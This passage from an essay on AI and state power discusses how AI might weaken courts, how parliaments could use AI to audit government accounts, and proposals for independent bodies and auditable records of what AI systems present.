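### Courts and parliaments with the same tools

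Taxpayers can go to court whether an official or an AI assessed their taxes. Modern courts could help protect a parliament, as the Imperial High Court did in Germany, by declaring illegal any tax it had not approved.

A modern court relies on officials and police to follow its rulings even when the government dislikes them. Replacing those officials and police with AI systems under the government's control could weaken the courts without changing any law. Kulveit and colleagues also think AI could come to draft laws, interpret them and perhaps decide cases. Law might then become too complicated for people to use without more AI. Lawyers already use AI to analyse documents, but these other changes are speculative.

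AI could complement assemblies as well as substitute for them, because parliaments can use it too. It reduces the work of reading accounts, so it should help an assembly audit a ministry as well as help the ministry audit taxpayers. After 1688 the English parliament could accept a large excise service partly because it could examine the accounts, and an assembly with good software could examine far more of them.

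If governments benefit most because they hold the records, as Chu and colleagues argue, giving parliament the same software will not remove the advantage. Its members would also need a legal right to see the records, as well as staff who did not work for the government. Boix recommends independent bodies to supervise how states and companies use information. Niu wants governments to keep records that outsiders can audit, showing what evidence an AI system presented, what it left out and what happened when someone questioned its answer.
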